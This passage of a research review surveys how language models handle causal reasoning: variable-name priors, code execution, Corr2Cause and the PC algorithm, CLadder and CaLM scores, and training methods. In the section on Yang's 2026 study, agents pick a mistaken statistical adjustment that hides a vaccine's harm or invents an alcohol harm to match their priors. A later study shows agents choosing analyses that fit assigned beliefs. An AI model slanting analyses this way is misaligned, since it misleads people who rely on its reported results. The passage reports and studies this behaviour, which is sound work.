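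| Hard | Mentions "potential confounders" and asks for nothing specific | 30.7 | 34.3 | 17.3 | 24.3 |
| Very hard | Asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome | 17.8 | 32.8 | 7.7 | 19.7 |

Scores in three of the four columns hardly change between "easy" and "medium", when the question stops naming the confounder. The largest drop in every column comes one step later, when the question stops asking for adjusted effects with uncertainty. Several of the rubrics award points for these, and some also award points for a diagnostic check and a discussion of limitations. Part of the drop therefore probably reflects models not being told what a full answer should contain, rather than failing to find the confounder themselves. The limit of 1,000 tokens, well under a thousand words, probably lowered scores too. But people often ask only whether a drug works, and they still need the adjusted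 answer.

### Does running code help?

In a figure caption, Du and colleagues write that code brings "substantial gains across every task" and moves the models closer together. Their own results contradict both claims. The best model gained in three categories and lost in the other three:

| o4-mini, percent of points | Direct | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding and spurious associations | 41.4 | 62.0 |
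| Interventions and experiments | 45.2 | 51.9 |
| Generalising to other populations | 44.5 | 50.7 |
| Counterfactuals | 18.6 | 17.0 |
| Mediation | 57.7 | 50.0 |
| Causal discovery | 37.0 | 26.7 |

Some weak models got worse overall. Mistral-7B fell from 14.4 to 7.7 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 17.9 to 12.9 percent. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 27 points to 35.

Scripts that failed to run explain much of the drop in the weak models' scores. When Du and colleagues let each model see the error message and try once more, Mistral-7B reached 17.6 percent, and each of the ten models averaged higher than it had without code, with gains from less than 1 point to almost 13.

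Code helped o4-mini most on tasks that involve splitting a table and counting again. Its score rose from 47 to 76 percent on Simpson's paradox, but fell from 41 to 23 percent on working out which of two variables causes the other, a task that requires setting up the right pair of regressions and interpreting them. The procedure may partly explain the drop, because a model that got an odd result could not run a second analysis. Current agents can run more than one, and the newer experiments below let them.

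### Premises that contradict common knowledge

A conflict can also arise without a dataset, when a prompt contradicts something the model has learned. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a prompt stating that the capital of France is London. It credits Longpre and colleagues (2021) with the finding that models often stick to the memorised fact.

Causal premises work the same way. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the story experiments described above, includes a story in which a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep and the lack of sleep makes her cheerful, so the job leads to happiness. GPT-4o did badly on such stories when asked directly, much as it did on the atypical web-based ones, and worked examples in the prompt did not fix the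 problem.

Variable names can affect a model's answers even when they don't conflict with the information given. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) took yes-or-no questions that state a causal graph and the probabilities needed to answer, and replaced words like "smoking" with placeholders like X₁. A model that worked from the stated graph would lose no accuracy. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 62 to 54 percent, not far above guessing. Nine larger open-weight models lost 6.7 points on average, and those from 2025 and 2026 did no better than those from 2024. Among the small models, accuracy fell by 21 points for stories about vaccines and 12 for stories about smoking, but did not fall for stories about water. All these models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning, so the result may not carry over to reasoning models.

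The evidence on whether written reasoning helps is mixed. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model was told that all cows are mammals and that some mammals are not birds. It reasoned step by step and concluded that "birds are not cows" was a valid deduction, although this true statement doesn't follow from the premises. *DERELAB* (2026) found confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task when new evidence went against an earlier belief, but extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B. Written reasoning may also fail to reveal a conflict between the prompt and the model's prior knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the first fascist dictator. A reasoning model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 replies,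 and nothing in its reasoning showed that it was overriding the request.

### The label swap on models of 2026

The models in the drink test date from 2024 and early 2025. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) reports a larger version of the test on four newer models, which worked as agents that could write code and fit any number of statistical models. Each agent received 20,000 synthetic health records and had to decide whether an exposure causes throat cancer. Only the exposure's name changed between versions of the records. It was called COVID-19 vaccination, "exposure X" or alcohol use, and each agent did 50 runs under each name.

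In the main version, the exposure was harmful, multiplying the odds of cancer by about 1.8 to 1.9 after adjustment for confounders measured beforehand. The files also listed clinic visits and medication recorded *after* the exposure. Adjusting for these is a mistake if the aim is to estimate the total effect, and here it made the harm look smaller. In a second version, the exposure had no effect, but adjusting for the later variables made it look harmful.

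| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exposure: extra "yes" answers for alcohol over vaccine | 88 points | 84 points | 70 points | None |
| No effect: extra "yes" answers for alcohol over vaccine | 56 points | 24 points | 44 points | 6 points |
| Harmful exposure: mistaken adjustment chosen (alcohol / vaccine) | 40% / 72% | 6% / 66% | 0% / 8% | 0% / 0% |
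| No effect: mistaken adjustment chosen (alcohol / vaccine) | 20% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

So the effect persists and is large in three of the four agents, but GPT-5.6 Sol shows that it is not inevitable. According to Yang, this agent often applied a fixed analytical rule whether or not the results fitted its beliefs. Even so, when the exposure had no effect, it wrongly answered "yes" in 26 to 40 percent of runs, depending on the name. In a companion task, its answers also depended on whether the same election data were labeled as coming from the United States or Venezuela.

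The other three models have a serious defence, because variable names should sometimes change the analysis. The drug table called for one analysis when its rows were age groups and another when they were blood pressure readings, although only the names differed. Similarly, an agent might believe that clinic visits play a different causal role for vaccines than for alcohol, but then it should treat those visits the same way in both versions of the data. GLM-5.2 instead favoured the mistaken adjustment for the vaccine when that reduced the apparent harm, and for alcohol when that created apparent harm. Gemini did the same on a smaller scale. Claude Opus 4.8 used the adjustment in two thirds of the vaccine runs where it hid a harmful effect, and never where it would have produced one. In the harmful version, it also kept looking for longer when the variable was the vaccine, running between four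 and five more commands after first fitting the correct model, compared with about one for alcohol.

Gemini's figures suggest that a variable's name can change the conclusion even when it doesn't lead to the mistaken adjustment. Gemini chose that adjustment in only 8 percent of vaccine runs, yet its verdicts differed by 70 points. So most of the difference must have come from how it interpreted its estimates or from other choices in the analysis.

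A second defence is that a good epidemiologist would also want stronger evidence before blaming a vaccine for throat cancer than before blaming alcohol. That is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which combines prior beliefs with the data, and Yang accepts that it can lead to better answers. It can justify a cautious verdict, but not shrinking the estimate by adjusting for the wrong variables, because readers then can't separate the evidence from the agent's opinion of vaccines. An agent that reported odds of 1.8 and said it doubted the result would be far more useful.

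Clearer instructions helped but did not solve the problem. When Yang told GLM-5.2 that the target was the total causal effect, the gap between alcohol and vaccine fell from 88 to 72 points. It fell to 54 when Yang also told the model that the visits and medication came after the exposure.

### Can the models read the data at all?

An agent may ignore surprising data because it relies on what it already knows or because it is bad at analysing data. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, used 18 questions about single-cell biology, such as which gene marks a certain type of cell. The questions concern patterns in data rather than causes, but prior knowledge can conflict with the data in the same way. Three Claude agents, including Opus 5.5, answered 95 percent correctly with the data files and 83 percent without any. Zhang and Li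 then edited the files so that the data supported a different answer. The agents followed the new evidence in 61 percent of runs and kept the old answer in 30 percent, usually without mentioning a conflict.

They also replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in the ten questions about genes. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent, while accuracy on the original files barely changed, so the agents had already been able to read the data. Zhang and Li point out that hiding the names also removes other cues, but it is hard to see how that would improve an analysis unless the names had been interfering with it.

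Some models rely on variable names much more than others. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, measured this in numerical prediction, which is again not a causal task. In one of their problems, a beam's bending depends much more on its depth than on its width. Depth equalled width in every example in the prompt, so only the names could show which mattered more, and swapping the names tended to reverse the predictions. The researchers then replaced some of the examples with ones that contradicted the names. On a scale from 0 (the names have no influence) to 1 (the model ignores the examples), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.81 with five examples in the prompt. With 20 examples, the names' influence fell towards zero as more of the examples contradicted them.

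That pattern resembles sensible updating more than stubbornness, and some models err in the other direction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models choosing a series of experiments overreacted to each new result. Yang's agents, however, had 20,000 records and still followed the label, perhaps because they had more freedom in how they used the data. An analyst can try another regression, while someone predicting a number from examples has few ways to explain the examples away. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) supports this explanation. Agents told to hold opposing beliefs often drew opposite conclusions from the same data, and after exploring the options they tended to select the final analysis that suited their assigned belief.

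Hiding the names is therefore a useful check but a poor general remedy. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, correct names greatly improved predictions from five examples, while names attached to the wrong columns gave almost no benefit. Hiding names does even more harm on causal questions, because an analyst who sees only X₁ and X₂ cannot know that one of them is age. An analyst could instead have the model choose its adjustment set from the variables' names and timing before it sees any estimate. The model could then no longer pick the adjustment that gives the expected answer, though any error in its assumed causal graph would remain.

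## Deriving causal structure from stated correlations

When variables are named only A, B and C, a language model has no facts about them to recall. It can still be given a list of which variables are correlated and which are not, and asked what must be true about their causes. Answering requires logic but no statistical work, because the list states as fact each independence that an analyst would have to test for in a sample.

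### From independences to arrows

*D-separation* is the rule for reading independences off a causal graph of any size. As in the drug example, holding a mediator or common cause fixed blocks the path through it. A collider blocks its path unless the variables held fixed include the collider or anything it affects. If holding a set of variables Z fixed blocks every path between two other variables, Z d-separates them, and the graph implies that they are independent given Z. Causal discovery also assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that no other independences arise by coincidence.

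The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works in the opposite direction, from independences to the graph:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Erase the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or with some set of others held fixed. Record that set.
3. Find each pair of unconnected variables that both connect to a third. If the third is not in the set recorded for the pair, it is a collider, so point both arrows into it.
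4. Give a remaining line a direction if the opposite direction would create a loop or a new collider.

Suppose that A and B are independent and that both correlate with C. Step 2 erases the line between A and B and records an empty set, because A and B are independent without holding any other variable fixed. C is not in that set, so the graph is A → C ← B. If C were a step between A and B, or their common cause, A and B would be correlated. So "A causes C" follows from the list.

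Now suppose all three correlate, but A and B become independent once C is held fixed. The same two lines remain, but C is now in the recorded set, so it cannot be a collider. Three graphs fit: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B. A causes C only in the first, so "A causes C" does not follow, although it may be true. These three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, and a claim follows only if it holds in every graph in it.

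Adding a variable D to the first example illustrates step 4. D correlates with the other three variables, but is independent of A and of B once C is held fixed. The line between C and D must point to D, because an arrow from D to C would make C a collider between A and D, which would leave A and D uncorrelated.

### The Corr2Cause benchmark

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, turned such puzzles into a benchmark called Corr2Cause. They generated every causal graph with two to six variables, 6,325 after dropping duplicates that differed only in their labels. They used d-separation to list the independences in each graph, and grouped the graphs that shared a list. Each question gives one list in plain English and claims that one variable causes another, directly or indirectly, or that two variables share a cause or an effect. The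 claim is valid if it holds in every graph in the group. The test set has 1,162 questions, nearly 90 percent of which involve five or six variables.

Only about 15 percent of the test claims are valid, so a program that always answers "no" is right 85 percent of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore use F1, calculated on the valid claims and given here on a scale from 0 to 100:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

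F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of valid claims that get a "yes", so always answering "no" scores 0. GPT-4 had a precision of 20.9 and a recall of 47.7, for an F1 of 29.1. Jin and colleagues compare this with 20.4 for uniform random guessing, but always answering "yes" scores higher than guessing. An older model, GPT-3 Curie, did that and scored 26.4, only 2.7 points below GPT-4.

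GPT-4 answered "no" to every claim that one variable directly causes another and "yes" to most claims of a common cause. It caught all the valid common-cause claims, but only 12 percent of its "yes" answers to such claims were correct. It seems to have applied the textbook warning that a correlation may be due to a common cause, regardless of what the premises implied. The prompt also told it to answer only "yes" or "no", which left no room to work through the algorithm. Letting it reason first would probably not have been enough, since GPT-3.5's score rose only from 21.7 to 25.4 when Jin and colleagues gave it two examples and told it to think step by step.

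Training on the benchmark produced a high score, but it depended on how the questions were worded. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on about 206,000 further questions, and the best, a small text classifier called RoBERTa-Large MNLI, scored 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when they reworded the test claims, for instance changing "directly causes" to "directly affects", and to 67.9 when they instead renamed the variables, turning A, B and C into Z, Y and X.

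Neither change affects the answer to any puzzle, so much of the 94.7 must have come from cues in the wording. Jin and colleagues found, for example, that claims containing the phrase "a cause for" were far more likely to be invalid, so a model could learn to reject them without looking at the premises. RoBERTa had learned something about structure, since it still scored well above any untrained model after both changes. After the renaming, it scored about 74 on direct causes but only 45 and 29 on the two kinds of indirect cause, mostly because it missed valid claims. The drop in scores shows that a high score after training on a benchmark's own questions is poor evidence of causal reasoning, but it doesn't show that language models cannot do such reasoning.

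### One step at a time

When a model makes mistakes in a long deduction, one remedy is to split the task into smaller steps. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, split the PC algorithm into eight fixed questions. With their method, PC-SubQ, the model first gives the fully connected graph, then uses the independences to remove edges, and so on. The eighth question is whether the claim holds. Each prompt includes worked examples and the earlier answers the model needs, but omits the earlier reasoning, which keeps the prompt short.

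All five models that Sgouritsa and colleagues tested did better this way than with any ordinary prompt, including one that told the model to apply the PC algorithm. Google's PaLM 2 improved the most, with its score rising from 30 to 64. Its score did not drop when the researchers renamed the variables in the instructions and worked examples so that they no longer matched the test questions. PaLM 2 did worse on puzzles with five or six variables than on smaller ones, where its accuracy was close to 100 percent. That high accuracy means little, because almost all the claims in the smaller puzzles are invalid.

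In PC-SubQ, the researchers plan the steps and the model only carries them out. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, can do more of the planning themselves. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave two of them the 1,162 test questions with a single prompt that outlined the algorithm. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6, about the same as PaLM 2 had scored with eight separate questions. Splitting the work into four prompts, one each for the lines, the colliders, the remaining arrows and the claim, raised o3-mini's score to 83.8 and DeepSeek-R1's to 79.8, but took about three times as much text.

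To find out what the extra working did, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar compared Llama 3.3 70B with a reasoning model built from it. They chose about 100 puzzles in which Llama had wrongly kept or erased a line and the reasoning model had not. The reasoning model rechecked each line repeatedly, with remarks like "Wait…", and took 66 small steps on average. Llama's errors tended to involve pairs of variables with fewer stated independences. A single stated independence is enough to erase a line, but Llama apparently often needed several before it did so.

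Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar regard the rechecking as a key reason for the better results. That is plausible, but their evidence is correlational. The reasoning model often revisited the lines that Llama got wrong, and the difficulty of those lines could explain both the rechecking and the errors. The sample also leaves out every puzzle in which the reasoning model rechecked its work and still made a mistake.

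### Writing the graph down first

Sun, Nogueira and colleagues tested newer models on the same questions in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026). They compared a single prompt that explains the PC algorithm with a two-step method. In the first step, the model fills in a form listing the variables, the lines, the unconnected pairs, the colliders and the arrows, leaving any undecided lines undirected. In the second step, it gets the form back and checks the claim against it. The model does both steps without an outside solver.

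| F1 on Corr2Cause, by year of study | Everything in one prompt | Split into steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 29.1 | not tested |
| PaLM 2 (2024) | 30 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 85.4 | 88.6 |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the prompts differ between studies and PaLM 2's score comes from an earlier version of the test that contained duplicates. The overall rise is far too large for these inconsistencies to explain. The strongest current models may well do better than GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that OpenAI has since retired.

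A question about five variables shows how a long deduction can fail. The premises leave six lines between variables: A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–E and C–D. A and B are independent, so C and E are both colliders between them. The line C–D must point to D, because B and D are unconnected and the other direction would create a new collider. The line A–D must point to D too, because the other direction would create the loop A → C → D → A. D is therefore a common effect of A and C, so the claim that A and C have a common effect is valid.

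Qwen3.5-27B, answering in one go, wrote 47,000 characters and got this wrong. On the path B → E ← A – D, it misidentified A as the collider, although the arrows meet at E. It concluded that A and D could not be connected, and answered "no". When it filled in the form first, it found the whole graph and answered "yes".

The form seems to matter more than the extra step. When Sun and colleagues let the model write its first-step analysis as ordinary prose, it scored 67.6, compared with 73.0 for the single prompt and 86.4 for the form in the same set of runs. The single prompt included a flawed instruction to treat the middle variable as a collider whenever the outer two are unconnected, without checking the recorded set, which would give the wrong graph in the second example above. This flaw probably doesn't explain the gain, because a related model, Qwen3.6-27B, did no better with the form's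 instructions than with the flawed prompt when it didn't have to fill in the form.

Sensitivity to wording has also largely disappeared. With a single prompt, Qwen3.5-27B scored 72.3 on renamed variables and 75.4 on reworded claims, compared with 73.0 on the original questions. It had not been fine-tuned on the benchmark, so it was less likely to depend on the benchmark's phrasing.

Most of the remaining errors arise in building the graph. In one full run, 81 percent of the questions yielded a properly formed graph, and 98 percent of those graphs implied the correct answer. Errors in building the graph could also explain why o3-mini scored 0.95 on arrows but 0.84 on the final claim in Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's results, even if it read its graphs correctly. A six-variable graph has about nine arrows, and one wrong arrow can make the answer wrong. In Sun and colleagues' results, the F1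 score on arrows was 0.90, but the whole graph was correct in only 76 percent of cases.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the model used its graph. They gave it a graph and a claim without the premises, then replaced the graph with another valid one that made the opposite answer correct. The model changed its answer in 90 percent of 192 cases. When it could also see the premises, which contradicted the new graph, it changed its answer to match the graph in only 28 percent of cases.

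Small models still do poorly on Corr2Cause. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* that five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters scored 22 to 35. They then trained the three smallest on 66,603 other causal problems, most of which asked for a probability or an effect in a given graph. Qwen3-4B improved from 32.3 to 47.7, and the other two gained 10 and 13 points. The gains are modest, but they came without training on Corr2Cause questions, so they are better evidence of a general skill than RoBERTa's score of 94.7.

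### Larger graphs

Writing down the graph matters much more with seven variables. Sun and colleagues generated 300 new questions from random seven-variable graphs, half of them with valid claims. Qwen3.5-27B scored 28.4 with a single prompt and 91.9 with the form. With the single prompt, it found only 18 percent of the valid claims. On eight-variable puzzles derived from a textbook network, the scores were 9.3 and 60.0, though only 20 of those claims were valid. Each score comes from a single run, but the puzzles were new, which helps rule out memorisation.

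Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that the difficulty with large graphs is fundamental. As a graph grows, the few words that distinguish it from a nearly identical one become a vanishingly small part of the description. They prove that a predictor cannot tell such graphs apart if it compares texts using a fixed measure of similarity and can give only limited weight to small differences. They argue that fine-tuning and worked examples in the prompt both produce predictors of this kind.

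The scores above make it doubtful that current reasoning models fit that description, and the experiments offered in support are also weak. Roy and Parbhoo built 18,000 questions with 7 to 24 variables. The accuracy of a RoBERTa model trained on such questions fell from 70 percent on the smallest graphs to 35 percent on the largest. But every claim in this test is invalid, so always answering "no" would score 100 percent. The result shows that RoBERTa answered "yes" too often on large graphs, but the test cannot show whether any method recognises a valid claim.

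One proposed remedy asks a language model which variables would change under various interventions and uses the answers to choose among candidate causal graphs. This method did much better on the same test, but nobody carries out the interventions. The model has only the stated correlations, which cannot distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class, however the question is worded.

### Hidden causes

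In every Corr2Cause question, the variables form a closed system, with none outside the list, and the valid answers depend on this assumption. In the first example, A and B were independent and both correlated with C. Suppose an unlisted variable causes both A and C, and A has no effect on C. A and B would still be independent, and both would still correlate with C. So if hidden causes are possible, it still follows that C causes neither A nor B, but not that A causes C.

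The fast causal inference (FCI) algorithm allows for hidden causes, and Jin and colleagues left a benchmark based on it to future work. *NoisyCausal* (2026) adds hidden confounders, irrelevant variables and missing information to causal stories, which makes them closer to the problems people face when they have real causal questions.

The closed system is easy to lose track of once real things replace the letters. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite some puzzles as everyday stories. In one, eating junk food and watching television are unrelated, both correlate with obesity, and the supposedly valid conclusion is that junk food directly affects obesity. But GPT-4 left out the sentence saying the system was closed, so poverty, for example, might drive both junk food consumption and obesity. In another story, GPT-4 kept the closed system, which contained only ice cream sales and swimming pool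 attendance, but explained their correlation by hot weather, which that system excludes. The claim that ice cream sales affect attendance was indeed invalid, but only because the correlation does not show which of the two affects the other.

Sgouritsa and colleagues later ran PC-SubQ on both stories, and PaLM 2 gave the expected answers. For the junk food story, the expected answer was "yes", which is a causal hallucination unless somebody has ruled out hidden causes.

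## Calculating causal effects from a given graph

Corr2Cause requires a model to work out a causal graph. Other tests supply the graph and the probabilities needed, and ask for the direction or size of an effect. The model has to choose the right formula and calculate the answer, but it doesn't have to know the subject or analyse any data.

### One question, step by step

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) gives an example set in an invented world. Traffic congestion affects appearance and rainfall, appearance affects temperature, and there are no other causal links. These links make no sense, so background knowledge doesn't help. The probability of high appearance is 0.4358 when congestion is low and 0.0511 when it is high. The task is to decide whether, in cases where congestion was low, high appearance would have been more likely if congestion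 had been high.

The estimand is the *effect of treatment on the treated* (ETT), the average effect among the cases that actually had a particular treatment, as opposed to everyone. Finding it takes three steps:

1. Read the graph. No arrow points into congestion, so there is no back-door path and nothing to adjust for. A model could go wrong here by adjusting for temperature, which is an effect of the outcome.
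2. Choose the formula. Without confounding, the low-congestion cases would have turned out like the high-congestion ones if their congestion had been high. The effect is therefore P(high appearance | low congestion) − P(high appearance | high congestion). A model could go wrong by reporting one of these probabilities instead of the difference.
3. Do the arithmetic: 0.4358 − 0.0511 = 0.3847.

The official answer is 0.3847 and "yes". The number is right, but the "yes" is wrong because high congestion would have made high appearance *less* likely. A model can therefore get every step right on this wording and still be marked wrong. Chen and colleagues also use two reworded versions of the question, which ask whether the probability would have been lower, and "yes" is correct for those.

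### CLadder, then and now

The best-known test of this kind is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, the same year as Corr2Cause. Its 10,112 yes-or-no questions cover association, intervention and counterfactuals (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025, *CRAwDAD*). Some questions use familiar variables, while others replace one variable with something irrelevant, so that ear shape affects tar in the lungs. Others use nonsense words throughout, as in "zory affects gwet".

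Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, reproduce a question about a couple and their alarm clock. Whether the husband sets the alarm affects whether his wife does, and both affect whether it rings. Does his setting it make it more likely to ring, leaving aside his influence on her? When he doesn't set it, she does 74 percent of the time, so his direct effect is

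0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) + 0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) = 0.32

where each bracket compares the chance of ringing with and without his action. The effect is positive, so the answer is "yes". The working printed with the question subtracts the wrong pairs of numbers, which would give 0.44, before stating the correct 0.32. Only the "yes" counts, so a model that made the same mistake would still get the mark.

In 2023, GPT-4 answered 62 percent of the questions correctly, not far above guessing. A prompt called CausalCoT, which told it to write out the graph, identify the type of question and derive a formula, raised this to 70 percent. With the prompt, GPT-4 scored 83 percent on association, 67 on intervention and 62 on counterfactuals. Without it, GPT-4 did as well with nonsense words (63 percent) as with familiar ones (62), though its accuracy was already too close to guessing to fall much.

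Some studies also grade the formula, which can make models look worse than they are. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, had four small models write formulas for CLadder questions. Mistral-7B scored 58 percent when its formulas had to match the reference exactly, and 94 percent when a program checked whether they were equivalent to the reference under the causal graph. Most of the formulas that passed only the second check contained a do(X) that the graph allows to be replaced with plain X. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score rose only from 88 to 90 percent.

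Reasoning models later did much better on the yes-or-no questions. Vamosi and Forkert found that Qwen3-32B got 84 percent of the full set right, and a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 78 percent. On the counterfactual questions, the two models scored only 72 and 68 percent. Letting them debate their answers raised their overall scores to 89 and 87 percent. The human score that papers often quote, 94.8 percent, comes from three graduate students who answered 100 questions.

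The best current models match that score, but it is unclear what this means. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's software. They also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on surface features such as the question's length, the probabilities in it and whether it contained words like "increase".

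| Percent correct | All questions | Collider questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 76.3 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 91.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 81.4 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without reasoning | 84.4 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5 | 69.7 |
| Random forest | 86.8 | 100 |

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the top models have most likely learned similar shortcuts from copies of CLadder in their training data. Removing the graph from the questions lowered five frontier models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

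The fragility is real, but the other results have explanations that don't imply faulty reasoning. The probabilities in a question often reveal the graph. In the alarm question, a reader can guess the arrows from how often the wife sets the alarm for each choice of the husband's and how often it rings for each combination of their choices. When there is no confounding, comparing two conditional probabilities is the correct causal calculation. In stories with familiar variables, general knowledge may suggest the answer even without numbers.

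The collider questions count against the explanation that models learned shortcuts. In one, talent and hard work both help students get into elite colleges and are negatively correlated among those admitted, and the model must decide whether talent affects hard work. The answer to such questions is always "no", or "yes" if the question is whether talent does *not* affect hard work, so the random forest gets them all right from the wording. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should find these questions the easiest, yet GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on them even with reasoning. Reasoning also improved the three newer models' overall scores by 9 to 15 points, whereas a memorised shortcut would not require reasoning. Still, a test on which a random forest scores 87 percent is a poor measure of the differences between strong models.

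The same commercial models did no better than guessing on *CounterBench* (2025), a similar test of counterfactuals with abstract variable names. All those that Clarke and colleagues tried scored between 48 and 53 percent, where guessing gives 50, while the random forest reached 79 percent. They take this as evidence that skill at CLadder does not carry over. But it is odd that GPT-5.5 with reasoning did as badly as GPT-3.5, since it got 94 percent of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals right. A problem with the prompt or the answer key could also produce these scores, and the one-word answers don't show which explanation is correct.

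### Colliders and human judgment

People have trouble with colliders too. If an admitted student lacks talent, it is more likely that hard work explains the admission, and if the student has talent, it is less likely. Psychologists call this *explaining away*. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on collider problems. In one, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility, and respondents rate how likely one of these three conditions is, given the others. The problems state no probabilities, so no single rating is correct. But the two causes should be unrelated when nothing is known about mobility, and when mobility is high, the presence of one cause should make the other less likely.

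The students explained away only weakly, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and wrongly treated the two causes as tending to occur together. Most models explained away more strongly and treated the causes as independent. This is partly a recent improvement. In an earlier comparison, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away but GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not.

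However, stronger explaining away is not always better. The 2026 study fitted each respondent's ratings to a model with a parameter for unmentioned causes. Most language models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones, while the students gave more weight to other causes. If mobility can also rise for many other reasons, learning about religion should change a judgment about urbanisation less. Real datasets nearly always have unmentioned causes, so an analyst would sometimes do better to reason as the students did.

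### Seven quantities from one table

*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* introduces CaLM, a benchmark that requires numbers as well as yes-or-no answers. Chen and colleagues use seven of its tasks. All seven can be answered for the blood-pressure version of the drug table, in which a coin toss decided who got the drug, if we again assume that nothing unmeasured affects both blood pressure and recovery.

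| Task | What it asks about the drug | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect (ATE) | How would recovery change if everyone took it instead of nobody? | +20 points |
| Effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) | The same, among patients who took it | +20 points |
| Controlled direct effect (CDE) | The same, with everyone's blood pressure fixed at one level | −5 points |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | The same, with each patient's blood pressure as it would be without the drug | −5 points |
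| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | How would recovery change if only blood pressure responded to the drug? | +25 points |
| Probability of necessity (PN) | Would a treated patient who recovered have stayed ill without it? | 30 to 78% likely |
| Probability of sufficiency (PS) | Would an untreated patient who stayed ill have recovered with it? | 38 to 100% likely |

The last two answers are ranges because the trial shows only that between 20 and 52.5 percent of patients would recover with the drug but not without it. Dividing these figures by the 67.5 percent who recovered with the drug gives the range for necessity, and dividing them by the 52.5 percent who stayed ill without it gives the range for sufficiency. The CaLM questions ask for one end of the range.

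### Training a small model to calculate

Chen and colleagues built a dataset called CauGym to test whether further training could teach these calculations. They generated random graphs with ten variables and gave the variables realistic names with sensible arrows, realistic names with random arrows, or meaningless four-letter names. Before training, their 14-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 27.2 percent on the CaLM tasks. They first trained it briefly on worked solutions, a step called a "cold start", and then compared five training methods.

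Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate correct worked solutions. DPO and KTO use a fixed set of good and bad solutions. DPO learns from pairs of a better and a worse solution, while KTO learns from single solutions labeled good or bad. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded when the final answer and its format are right. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, while GRPO compares each solution's reward with the average for several solutions to the same question.

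| Percent correct | CaLM tasks | Confounder present | Redundant information | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 51.0 | 39.2 | 50.1 | 51.9 |
| DPO | 52.4 | 39.0 | 48.3 | 55.3 |
| KTO | 57.4 | 38.2 | 51.3 | 56.6 |
| SFT | 70.2 | 53.9 | 66.3 | 54.4 |
| PPO | 92.1 | 80.8 | 88.9 | 78.2 |
| GRPO | 93.5 | 86.5 | 92.0 | 86.5 |

A model trained with GRPO on only 3,500 questions reached 93.5 percent. Without such training, OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4 percent, DeepSeek-R1 57.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.8.

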